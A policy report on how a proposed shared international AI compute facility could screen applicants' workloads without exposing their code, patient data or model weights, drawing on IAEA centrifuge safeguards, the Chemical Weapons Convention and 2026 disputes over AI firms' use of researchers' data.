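# Protecting applicants' code, data and model weights when a shared international AI compute facility screens their workloads

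## What must a reviewer learn about a workload, and what could the applicant lose?

A shared international AI compute facility is a proposed data centre, or group of data centres, where states, firms and research groups would run AI jobs under rules agreed by many governments. No such facility has been built, as far as the public record shows. The applicant is the state, firm or research group that asks to run a job. The reviewer is the person or body that checks the job beforehand and decides whether it may run. The host state is the country where the machines are located. The main difficulty, familiar from arms control, is that the reviewer has to see enough to judge the job, but the applicant may lose control of whatever the reviewer sees.

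A workload is a computing job, together with its code, data, starting model and settings. Most of the workloads at issue either train an AI model or use one. A model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Training runs examples through the function and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve by some measure. Using a finished model doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that adapts already trained weights to a narrower task. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

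The idea of a shared facility follows from the idea of a cap on computing power ("compute"). In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to cap compute for advanced AI worldwide. Compute is the natural thing to cap because inspectors can count it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out, whereas chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. If states adopted a cap strict enough that most firms and governments could no longer keep large clusters of their own, many of them would still have legitimate work to do. A shared facility would give them somewhere to do it, give reluctant states a reason to sign, and leave inspectors with fewer sites to watch.

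Parts of this arrangement have already been proposed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlined an international agency that would both spread access to AI and monitor compliance, with access to scarce chips as a key incentive to join. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. The paper also describes regulators approving large training runs in advance, and a US-led joint project that would gather such runs at heavily secured sites. The UN board's brief describes compute providers checking a developer's notification before granting access and, as a separate option, neutral data centres that the parties would jointly build and guard. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, argue for shared machines for a reason unrelated to a cap, which is to give access to countries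 that cannot build enough of their own.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today. It rates agreements to regulate what data centres compute as unverifiable today, but within reach after five years of serious effort. A shared facility that screens jobs involves both kinds of agreement. Pooling is rated verifiable because joint institutions tend to show their members what the shared resources are doing, which an applicant with secrets would not want.

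### A hospital consortium and its 140 gigabytes

Suppose a consortium of hospitals wants a model to read and summarise clinical notes. It licenses a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) from a developer. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the file is about 140 gigabytes. The consortium plans to fine-tune the model on patient records, using 64 chips for about two days.

That is a small job. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, the total comes to

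64 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 172,800 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so this budget is enough to train on about ten billion tokens of clinical text. Belfield says that by 2024 extra scrutiny had become standard at 10²⁶ operations, more than 20,000 times this budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, covers only the oversight of thousands of chips running for multiple months. Under rules of that kind, the hospitals' job would never be reviewed. It is reviewed here only because a strict cap has left the consortium nowhere else to run it, and that ought to limit how much delay and disclosure the review may impose.

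### What the reviewer needs to know

Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the exact rules, much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code went into a job, so that someone can run the desired tests on them. For a single application, that means answering roughly six questions. The middle column of the table below gives the least information that would answer each.

| Question | Least information that answers it | The hospitals' answer |
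|---|---|---|
| Does the job train a model or only use one? | Whether the job saves changed weights at the end | It trains |
| How much compute does it take? | Type of chip, number of chips, hours | 64 chips, about two days |
| Which model does it start from? | Name, version, and a fingerprint of the file to compare with the developer's | A licensed 70-billion-parameter model |
| What kind of data goes in? | Category, source and volume, plus a check for forbidden categories | Patient records, about ten billion tokens |
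| What is it for? | A signed statement from someone answerable for it | Summaries of clinical notes |
| What will the model be able to do afterwards? | Scores on agreed tests of the finished model | Better medical summaries, and no new dangerous skills |

A reviewer can learn how much compute a job uses with almost no loss to the applicant, because the facility can read the figure off its own meters. Inspectors who do not own the chips need cleverer methods. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and treats a late reply as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. A reviewer can also tell fairly easily whether a job trains a model or only runs one, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split of compute between the two among the things that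 inspectors could verify now or soon. However, a job that only runs a model can still contribute to training, because someone could later train another model on the text it produces.

The starting model has only one row, but it can account for almost all the compute behind the finished product. If the developer originally trained the hospitals' model on 15 trillion tokens, that training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb. A reviewer who counts only the two days of fine-tuning would then see less than a thousandth of the total. If the developer has registered the model somewhere, the reviewer can use the file's name and fingerprint to account for the rest without anyone opening the file.

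A reviewer can check part of the data declaration from totals alone, without reading any patient's file. The declared ten billion tokens fit the declared chips and hours. If the consortium had declared one billion, the reviewer could fairly ask whether the job passes over the records ten times or uses the other nine tenths of its compute for something else. But totals cannot show that the tokens are clinical notes. A reviewer who worries about, say, pathogen data hidden among them needs a person or software to inspect the data itself.

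Purpose is the weakest of the six. No instrument measures it, so the reviewer has a statement and a name to hold responsible.

The question about abilities is hard to answer in advance, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. Belfield gives this as the reason governments use compute as a stand-in for risk. Before the job runs, the applicant can offer a prediction and a plan for testing. Afterwards, somebody can test the finished model by running it, without taking a copy away. The reviewer has little use for a readable copy of the weights, the most expensive file in the application. According to the UN board's brief, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are inadequate for verifying them to other parties, and even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

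The table omits code because none of the six questions can be answered from code alone. A reviewer wants the code as evidence that the job that runs is the one described in the application. If other evidence could show this, the reviewer would have much less reason to read the code.

All of this assumes a rule definite enough to test. Baker and colleagues warn that one can verify that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, without knowing whether those limits address the danger that worried people. A vague rule also weakens confidentiality, because a reviewer who must confirm that a workload involves "nothing dangerous" has reason to ask for everything, when checking for "fewer than X operations" would require only a measurement of compute use.

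### What the applicant could lose

An application contains several kinds of secret besides the model, and they leak in different ways.

The size of model weights protects them from theft mainly when the facility limits outgoing traffic. Without a limit, 140 gigabytes can cross a 10-gigabit network link in under two minutes, and they also fit on a pocket-sized drive. At one megabyte a second, the same file takes about 39 hours to send, which gives a guard or an alarm some time to detect the transfer. A traffic limit gives less protection to many fine-tuned models, because many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, perhaps a few hundred megabytes for a model of this size. A thief who can get the original elsewhere needs only the add-on. In the hospitals' case, most of the weights belong to the developer that licensed them to the consortium, and it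 will want to know who else can reach them.

An algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method for building or training models, may fit on one page. A page of text is about three kilobytes, nearly fifty million times smaller than the weights, and a competent reader can memorize the method. Limits on network traffic can't stop it from leaving that way, and nobody can make the reader forget it. The hospitals probably have no such secret, because they would be using standard fine-tuning methods. For a leading AI developer, it could be the most valuable thing in the application.

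Code is an intermediate case. It contains the method in working form, settings that took money and failed experiments to find, and perhaps security holes that an attacker could use. For review, a greater concern than theft of the code is that someone who understands the method may not need the code. A rule against reviewers taking files away therefore protects the files better than the idea.

A data leak would harm patients, who never applied to the facility. Ten billion tokens of clinical text come to some 40 gigabytes, but one patient's file is small enough to copy easily, and leaking it is enough to do that patient the full harm. The consortium owes patients confidentiality and cannot waive it on their behalf in exchange for faster approval. It may also have duties under its own country's law that conflict with the host state's law, and Li and Mueller put that conflict first among the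 questions to settle before sharing infrastructure. The fine-tuned weights need protection as well as the raw records, because models can memorise passages of their training text and the weights may therefore contain fragments of patient records.

### Who could reach it, and on whose machines

Most work on verifying AI treaties assumes that a state or firm owns its data centres and has to convince outsiders about what happens inside them. Harack and colleagues call the owner the Prover and the outsiders the Verifier. The six layers of checking in Baker and colleagues' paper are largely ways to find out what happens in someone else's data centre: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In this arrangement, the Prover controls the doors, the guards and the administrator passwords, and the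 Verifier has to negotiate every device it brings in.

At a shared facility, the applicant's secrets sit on hardware that the facility owns. This makes the reviewer's work easier, as with the meters, but leaves the applicant more exposed. During review, people read what the applicant hands over. While the job runs, the chips must process the records and weights in readable form, and on an ordinary server whoever administers the machine can read them too. Li and Mueller therefore tell governments to ask who has physical access to a shared facility, and how it protects sensitive workloads during processing as well as in storage. Confidential computing, which runs a job in hardware-protected memory, is designed to stop administrators from reading the data during processing, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it holds against every state.

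The facility's staff have the most direct access. Without special hardware, an administrator can copy code, records and weights during the two-day run, and a technician can get at a fair amount by opening the machines. Staff may not recognise a valuable training method, but those who would are probably the ones a facility most wants to hire. A fair assessment compares this risk with the one the applicant already runs on its own systems. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company yet met the third level of RAND's five-level security scale, at which a firm can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. A hospital is unlikely to have better security than an AI company.

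The host state can reach everything that the staff can reach, since it can put legal pressure on them. It also controls the power supply, the cables and the ground under the building, and it can invoke emergency powers. It has the time and the laboratories to take a chip apart.

A competitor with a seat among the reviewers can learn about a rival's project without the break-in, bribe or job on neighbouring machines to pick up stray signals that an outsider would need. This is plausible because Belfield expects governance of the most advanced AI to concern five to ten companies, and people who understand such workloads well enough to judge them will often have worked for one of those companies or for a government that backs it. Such a reviewer learns the project's purpose, scale, timing and starting model even if the application gives only the minimum. A reviewer who also reads the code learns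 any short secret in it, and may do so without committing any misconduct that could be detected.

### Two disputes of 2026

Two disputes in September 2026 were about the fear that whoever runs a machine may learn from what passes through it. Neither produced evidence of theft. Both involved commercial AI services, whose owners also train models. A shared facility might not train any, but it would put rivals' work on the same machines.

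On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Buckmaster said the staff replied that it did not look up user data, but gave no answer when asked again about training. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and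 adopted their method. Buckmaster did not accuse anyone of using the drafts, saying, "I do not know whether our data was used."

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says the proofs differ significantly. For the related Euler equations, the results differ too, since the breakdown the pair found requires an outside force on the fluid and the one OpenAI's system found does not. OpenAI concedes in the same post that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might, "while unlikely", have helped to improve its models. A day later, the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Both statements can be true, because the later one covers only those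 two months. Any likeness could also have an innocent explanation, since both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, saw the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use tools from companies like OpenAI on unpublished work. At present, researchers rely mostly on company policy for protection. By default, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs, but people with personal accounts have to opt out. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company follows its policy.

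OpenAI says it started work on September 1 because it had heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and about 88 hours after the launch a group of about 10,000 agents had the proof. A competitor with that much compute may gain nearly as much from knowing that a problem can be solved as from a copy of someone's draft. A rival among the reviewers could get that knowledge from an application's purpose line, even if the applicant's files were encrypted.

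The other dispute concerns biology. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents running its Claude model had found an enzyme system reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind gene editing, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported a University of Copenhagen researcher's reply that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that collects the press coverage, gives the details. The researcher, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later versions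 of Claude on what they told it. Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes with no stated role in either project, said many in the field knew about these systems, which makes an independent discovery more plausible.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats in it. The transcripts are decent evidence of how the search went, but they cannot settle Mestre's question about what went into the model before the search began, for which outsiders have only Anthropic's word.

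## How does the IAEA inspect plants without taking away their secrets?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have done work similar to the reviewer's since the 1960s. They check that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons, and the agency calls these checks safeguards. Inspectors must enter plants whose owners compete with one another and whose designs other governments would like to copy. Nobody has applied safeguards to AI workloads, so they are only an analogy for screening at a shared compute facility, and the analogy is poor in some respects.

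Uranium enrichment plants are the hardest to inspect without exposing secrets. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Reactor fuel usually contains up to 5%, and weapons material about 90%. A gas centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas very fast in thousands of machines, which are piped together in groups called cascades. Inspectors have good reason to look at the machines because the same ones can make either product, but the owner may refuse in order to protect a design that was very hard to develop.

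### What the agreements promise

The rules come from three model texts, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. INFCIRC/66, from the 1960s, covers particular plants and shipments. INFCIRC/153, of 1972, is the template for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, and it covers all their peaceful nuclear material. INFCIRC/540, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gives inspectors access to more places. (INFCIRC is short for "information circular".)

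INFCIRC/66 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its staff may pass such secrets only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised. INFCIRC/153 keeps the duty of secrecy, but both texts let the agency give specific information to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states, when the agency's work requires it. A plant's confidential details can therefore lawfully reach the governments of its competitors during a dispute over compliance.

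The agency must also limit its requests to the minimum information it needs. This limit is useful because the need is defined. Under INFCIRC/153, inspections are meant to detect in time the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency sets that quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kilograms in uranium below that level. An operator can therefore ask how a given drawing would help inspectors detect a diversion of that size.

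Some relevant design documents are too sensitive to hand over. If the state asks, the agency must be prepared to examine them on the state's premises. The agency takes no copy, but the state must keep the documents available for another look. A state can also ask the agency to draw a special boundary around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area, and the step can stay closed to them.

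The state also has a say in who inspects its plants. The Director General proposes each inspector by name, nationality and qualifications, and under INFCIRC/153 the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the agency must propose someone else, though repeated refusals that impede inspection go to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector whom the Board has approved is instead accepted by default unless the state objects within three months. State officials may accompany inspectors as long as they don't delay them, and inspectors may not run the plant's equipment or give orders to its staff.

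A state may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The agency learns the amount and composition of the material, but nothing classified about its use. If an AI agreement had a similar clause for military workloads, the reviewer would learn only how many chip-hours those workloads used.

All these rights belong to states, so a company has to rely on its government to invoke them. In the United States, companies send their information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which by default passes everything on to the IAEA. The NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (10 CFR 75.13) lets a company ask that a particularly sensitive document not be physically sent to the IAEA. The company must ask when it files the document, mark the sensitive part and give its reasons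 in full. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with inspectors. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the document stays and inspectors can read it.

The rule gives the company only limited protection, because inspectors still read the document. It prevents a second copy from being kept in Vienna, where a thief or a careless official could expose it. The NRC may also withhold some information from inspectors altogether, where the safeguards agreements allow it. The United States has more room to do this than most countries because, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it accepts safeguards voluntarily.

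### The centrifuge halls

These promises did not settle whether an inspector could enter a centrifuge hall. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded recollections, a former IAEA official describes how the operator of the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo refused to let an inspector in. From outside, inspectors could not give assurance that the plant had diverted nothing, or that it was not enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

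Almelo belonged to Urenco, a joint enterprise of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Inspection rules would not have stopped him, because his job gave him access to the documents. A shared compute facility should probably guard against leaks by its own technicians at least as carefully as leaks by its reviewers.

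In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, a study of released government documents, Walker (2017) found that disputes between states and inspectorates, especially over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model approach for inspecting centrifuge plants by more than a decade. The three Urenco partners also disagreed among themselves. By late 1981, Walker found, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would settle terms for the Almelo plant with the inspectors on its own.

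The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a forum that began in November 1980, ended the deadlock. Its six countries (the three Urenco partners, the United States, Japan and Australia) all held centrifuge technology. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

In a US contribution to the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and ways of using them to ten strategies for a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. These ranged from having inspectors walk the halls with portable detectors every week to every month, to using monitors on the roof or behind openings in the wall, with little or no entry by anyone. The floor of the hall offered inspectors the most information but also exposed the most technology. Gordon and colleagues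 did not divide it into safer and riskier parts because they thought every corridor would reveal about as much.

They also considered having a plant employee carry a portable camera wherever the inspector directed, but judged this impractical because the plant would control the camera and could film somewhere else. Fixed cameras were acceptable because the inspector could check their position and view. An AI applicant that offers to run the reviewer's tests on its own machines and send back the results raises much the same problem as the portable camera, so the reviewer needs separate evidence that the tests ran on the right files.

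In early 1983 the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the terms. Operators would let inspectors into the halls within two hours of a request, which might come during a scheduled visit or without warning. Inspectors would enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year at plants up to a certain size. They would make another 12 to 15 visits a year to the areas outside the halls to check records and measure uranium.

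In the two hours, an operator can cover a sensitive piece of equipment and find an escort, but would struggle to rebuild the pipework of a cascade that had been making bomb material. Once inside, inspectors can compare the visible layout with the declared one and take radiation readings. The rotors spin inside closed casings, so a walk through the hall reveals little about their materials or bearings. The pipes, valves and arrangement of the machines are harder to hide, but limiting the number of visits limits how much inspectors learn about them.

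Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports the project's conclusion that this was the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants. Menzel led the US delegation, so this is a participant's judgement. A conference abstract, *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, states that the approach minimised the risk of revealing sensitive information but does not measure that risk. Walker's archival research, as summarised in the Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, shows that political compromise largely settled the question of access to the halls. It probably helped that all six governments, two of which had nuclear weapons, undertook to apply the approach at their own plants, because each would then have to accept whatever it demanded of the others.

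### Weighing the uranium

The compromise was possible because the agreed question was about uranium, and an inspector can measure uranium without understanding the machine that processed it. An enrichment plant divides its feed into two streams, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails. It creates no uranium, so the amounts have to balance:

feed = product + tails

The uranium-235 has to balance as well:

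(feed × its share) = (product × its share) + (tails × its share)

Boyer and colleagues use a plant that takes natural uranium at 0.711% and makes product at 5%, leaving tails at 0.34%. Solving the two equations for one kilogram of product gives these amounts:

| Stream | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 12.56 kg | 0.711% | 89.3 g |
| Product | 1.00 kg | 5% | 50.0 g |
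| Tails | 11.56 kg | 0.34% | 39.3 g |

An inspector can check every line with a scale, a radiation detector and some laboratory samples. The calculation does not use the rotor's speed, its material or the design of its bearings. Over a longer period, the agency adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with the stock actually present. It reports the difference as "material unaccounted for", together with the measurements' limits of accuracy. The closed area around a sensitive process step can work for the same reason. If inspectors measure everything that crosses the boundary, they can detect any loss of uranium inside it that is larger than the measurement error.

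The IAEA uses seals and cameras between visits, and its inspectors wipe surfaces for dust when they are on site. Analyzing these swipes can reveal the enrichment level from a particle smaller than a speck of dust, but it takes days or weeks, according to an explainer republished by Georgia Tech.

Measurements still reveal some sensitive information. A year's totals reveal the plant's capacity, and an inspector who had also counted the machines could divide that capacity by the count to get the output per machine, which a competitor would want to know. Similarly, if a compute facility published an applicant's chip-hours and a reviewer mentioned the model's test scores, the two figures together could do similar damage, even if each seemed harmless alone.

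### What the compromise missed

Material accounting covers only declared uranium. An operator could bring in undeclared feed, run it through the plant and remove both the product and the tails, and the declared material would still balance. If the product were ordinary reactor-grade uranium, radiation readings in the hall would raise no alarm, but a hidden plant elsewhere could enrich it further.

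The Hexapartite project did not deal with this possibility. Boyer and colleagues write that the IAEA first seriously addressed the timely detection of such production at a meeting in April 2005, 22 years after the project ended. When they wrote in 2006, inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect it. Part of the problem was the question the parties had agreed on, so more visits to answer it would not have helped much.

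One method is a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator enters its declarations each day and cannot later revise them. The operator also keeps the uranium cylinders on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random and compare the entries with what they find, so the operator has to commit to its declarations before it knows which day they will check.

Boyer and colleagues worked out how many visits this needs. They assumed that an operator secretly used a fifth of the capacity of a large plant. It would need 19 days to make 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form, at some point in the 351 days when it could not be sure of an inspection. With *r* random visits, the chance that at least one falls within those 19 days is

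1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*

Thirteen visits bring this to just over 50%, the agency's target for this kind of material. Four would give only 20%. Fewer inspections also mean longer delays for the operator. To verify the declared cylinders with six inspections a year, the plant would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days, compared with 11 days for 18 inspections.

### Managed access

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA's members spent the next six years developing the Additional Protocol, which set out how to look for undeclared activity. It lets inspectors into any place on a nuclear site and into some locations that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. Because this wider access could expose more secrets, Article 7 provides for managed access to protect them.

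Under Article 7, a state may ask for arrangements to protect commercially sensitive information, meet safety requirements, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. The arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there. A state may therefore cover a control panel, although Article 7 does not list which covers are acceptable. If the cover prevents the inspector from answering the question that prompted the visit, the two sides have to find another way to answer it.

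The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, does have such a list in its rules for inspections that one state demands of another. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, put shrouds over equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random and inspect only those. The list is a useful drafting model, but there is little evidence of how well it works in practice, since no state requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

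Negotiators of the Additional Protocol disagreed about how much notice inspectors should give a plant. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, report that Algeria wanted at least 36 hours' notice everywhere, and Egypt and Syria at least 48. The agency's staff responded with results from field trials, in which inspectors already on a site had reached the place they asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The final text requires at least 24 hours' notice in general, and two hours or occasionally less when inspectors are already on the site for another purpose.

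The negotiators also argued about who could approve new inspection techniques. Several governments wanted each state to have a veto, because a phrase allowing "other objective measures" seemed to expose them to methods they had never seen. Germany objected that inspections would then differ from state to state. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, new techniques at declared locations ended up requiring consultation with the state concerned and the Board's agreement, which meant that the Board had reviewed them without objection. A compute facility would face the same argument whenever it wanted to introduce a new scanning tool, and probably far more often, since software changes faster than radiation detectors.

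### Have inspection bodies kept their secrets?

The public record is mixed, and it can't give a precise answer because leaks can go unrecorded. An inspector can remember a design without leaving a trace, and neither the agency nor the state has much reason to announce a leak that nobody else has noticed.

One proven theft from the IAEA came to light in November 2012, when hackers calling themselves Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists who had worked with the agency. According to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012), the agency confirmed that the information came from an old server it had shut down some time before. The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* reports that the hackers then released more data and claimed to have access to "highly sensitive information". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive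 nuclear information*, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, was confident that nobody had stolen safeguards information, but admitted that the agency did not know everything about the incident. The theft of plant secrets has therefore not been established.

In June 2025 Iranian media said that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA passing the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to Israel. On 5 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran* and Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Ten days later, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman complained that agency reports had repeatedly been leaked to Western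 media before their official release. These three articles, all from state news outlets, establish that Iranian officials made the accusations but not that the accusations are true.

The complaint about early publication is the most believable because part of it is visible to anyone. News agencies regularly quote confidential IAEA reports on Iran within hours of their circulation to member states. These stories don't show who leaked the reports. Any government that receives a report could pass it to a journalist, so the contents could get out even if the agency's staff followed every rule.

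In May 2025 the agency reported to its Board that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and Grossi told journalists the following month that this was clear. At a shared compute facility, a reviewer's notes need the same protection as the application, because an applicant who read them would learn which parts of its declaration the reviewer doubted and which parts nobody had thought to check.

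By then Iran's relations with the agency were close to collapse. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran announced an end to cooperation and removed cameras from its centrifuge halls, according to the Georgia Tech explainer. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, The New Indian Express, 2026). A state that owns a plant can always stop cooperating with inspectors. An applicant at a shared compute facility could stop submitting jobs, but it could not close the building where its earlier files were still stored.

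The worst known abuse of an inspection body happened in Iraq in the 1990s. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and it relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999 the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' remote monitoring system and used it to listen to Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

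No court or UN inquiry established all the details, and much of the evidence came from unnamed officials. But the admissions came from the side that did the spying, so they are much stronger evidence than an accusation from its target would be. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. The episode is a reason not to dismiss Iran's charges merely because Iran has an interest in making them.

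The Americans took military intelligence from Iraq. None of these cases involved an inspector selling a company's centrifuge design to a competitor, and no such case seems to be publicly known. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about AI, where a stolen idea would be shorter and easier to use than a centrifuge design, and much harder to recognise as stolen.

### What happens after a leak

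The Additional Protocol covers confidentiality in one short article. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" that includes principles for handling information, conditions of employment and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. It leaves the details to the agency, subject to the Board's approval and periodic review.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives companies more written protection than the nuclear rules do, through a Confidentiality Annex that is part of the treaty. The convention is perhaps also a closer precedent for AI, because its inspectors visit large numbers of ordinary commercial plants. Employees of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential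 information about activities on its territory. When the OPCW appraises inspectors, it must specifically consider how well they have protected such information.

The Annex also sets out how to handle breaches of confidentiality. The Director-General must promptly start an investigation if a member state alleges a breach or if there are sufficient signs of one. The Director-General can discipline staff who broke the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Disputes involving both a state and the organisation go to a special commission of the member states. The organisation itself is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company could bear the whole loss even if the culprit is punished. This gap would surely concern an AI developer with a valuable method.

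In 2019, internal documents about the inquiry by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Both disagreed with the OPCW's conclusions about the attack and thought it had disregarded evidence. Similarly, a rule that protects an applicant's files would also bind a reviewer who believes the compute facility has approved a dangerous job, so the facility would need an internal body to which that reviewer could safely appeal.

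Rules for staff don't protect against outsiders. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In this case, the host state protected the organisation.

### How much of this works for code

The nearest thing to a scale at a compute facility is the meter that records which chips ran and for how long. For the hospitals' fine-tuning job it shows about 4.42 × 10²¹ operations at the assumed speed, while the declared model and text should take

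6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The difference, the computing equivalent of material unaccounted for, is about 5%, or two and a half hours' work for all 64 chips. This measurement is much less precise than weighing uranium because chips run different jobs at different efficiencies. If the assumed speed were wrong by a fifth, nearly ten hours of undeclared work could go undetected.

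A more serious difference is that the meter measures nothing equivalent to enrichment. An inspector who measures 90% uranium-235 knows that the material is suitable for a bomb, whoever made it and whatever they say it is for. An inspector can't identify a dangerous workload from a count of operations, because the count would be the same for clinical notes and for pathogen data. The nuclear approach therefore carries over rather well to a rule that limits compute, but not to a rule about what a model learns to do, which the count doesn't measure.

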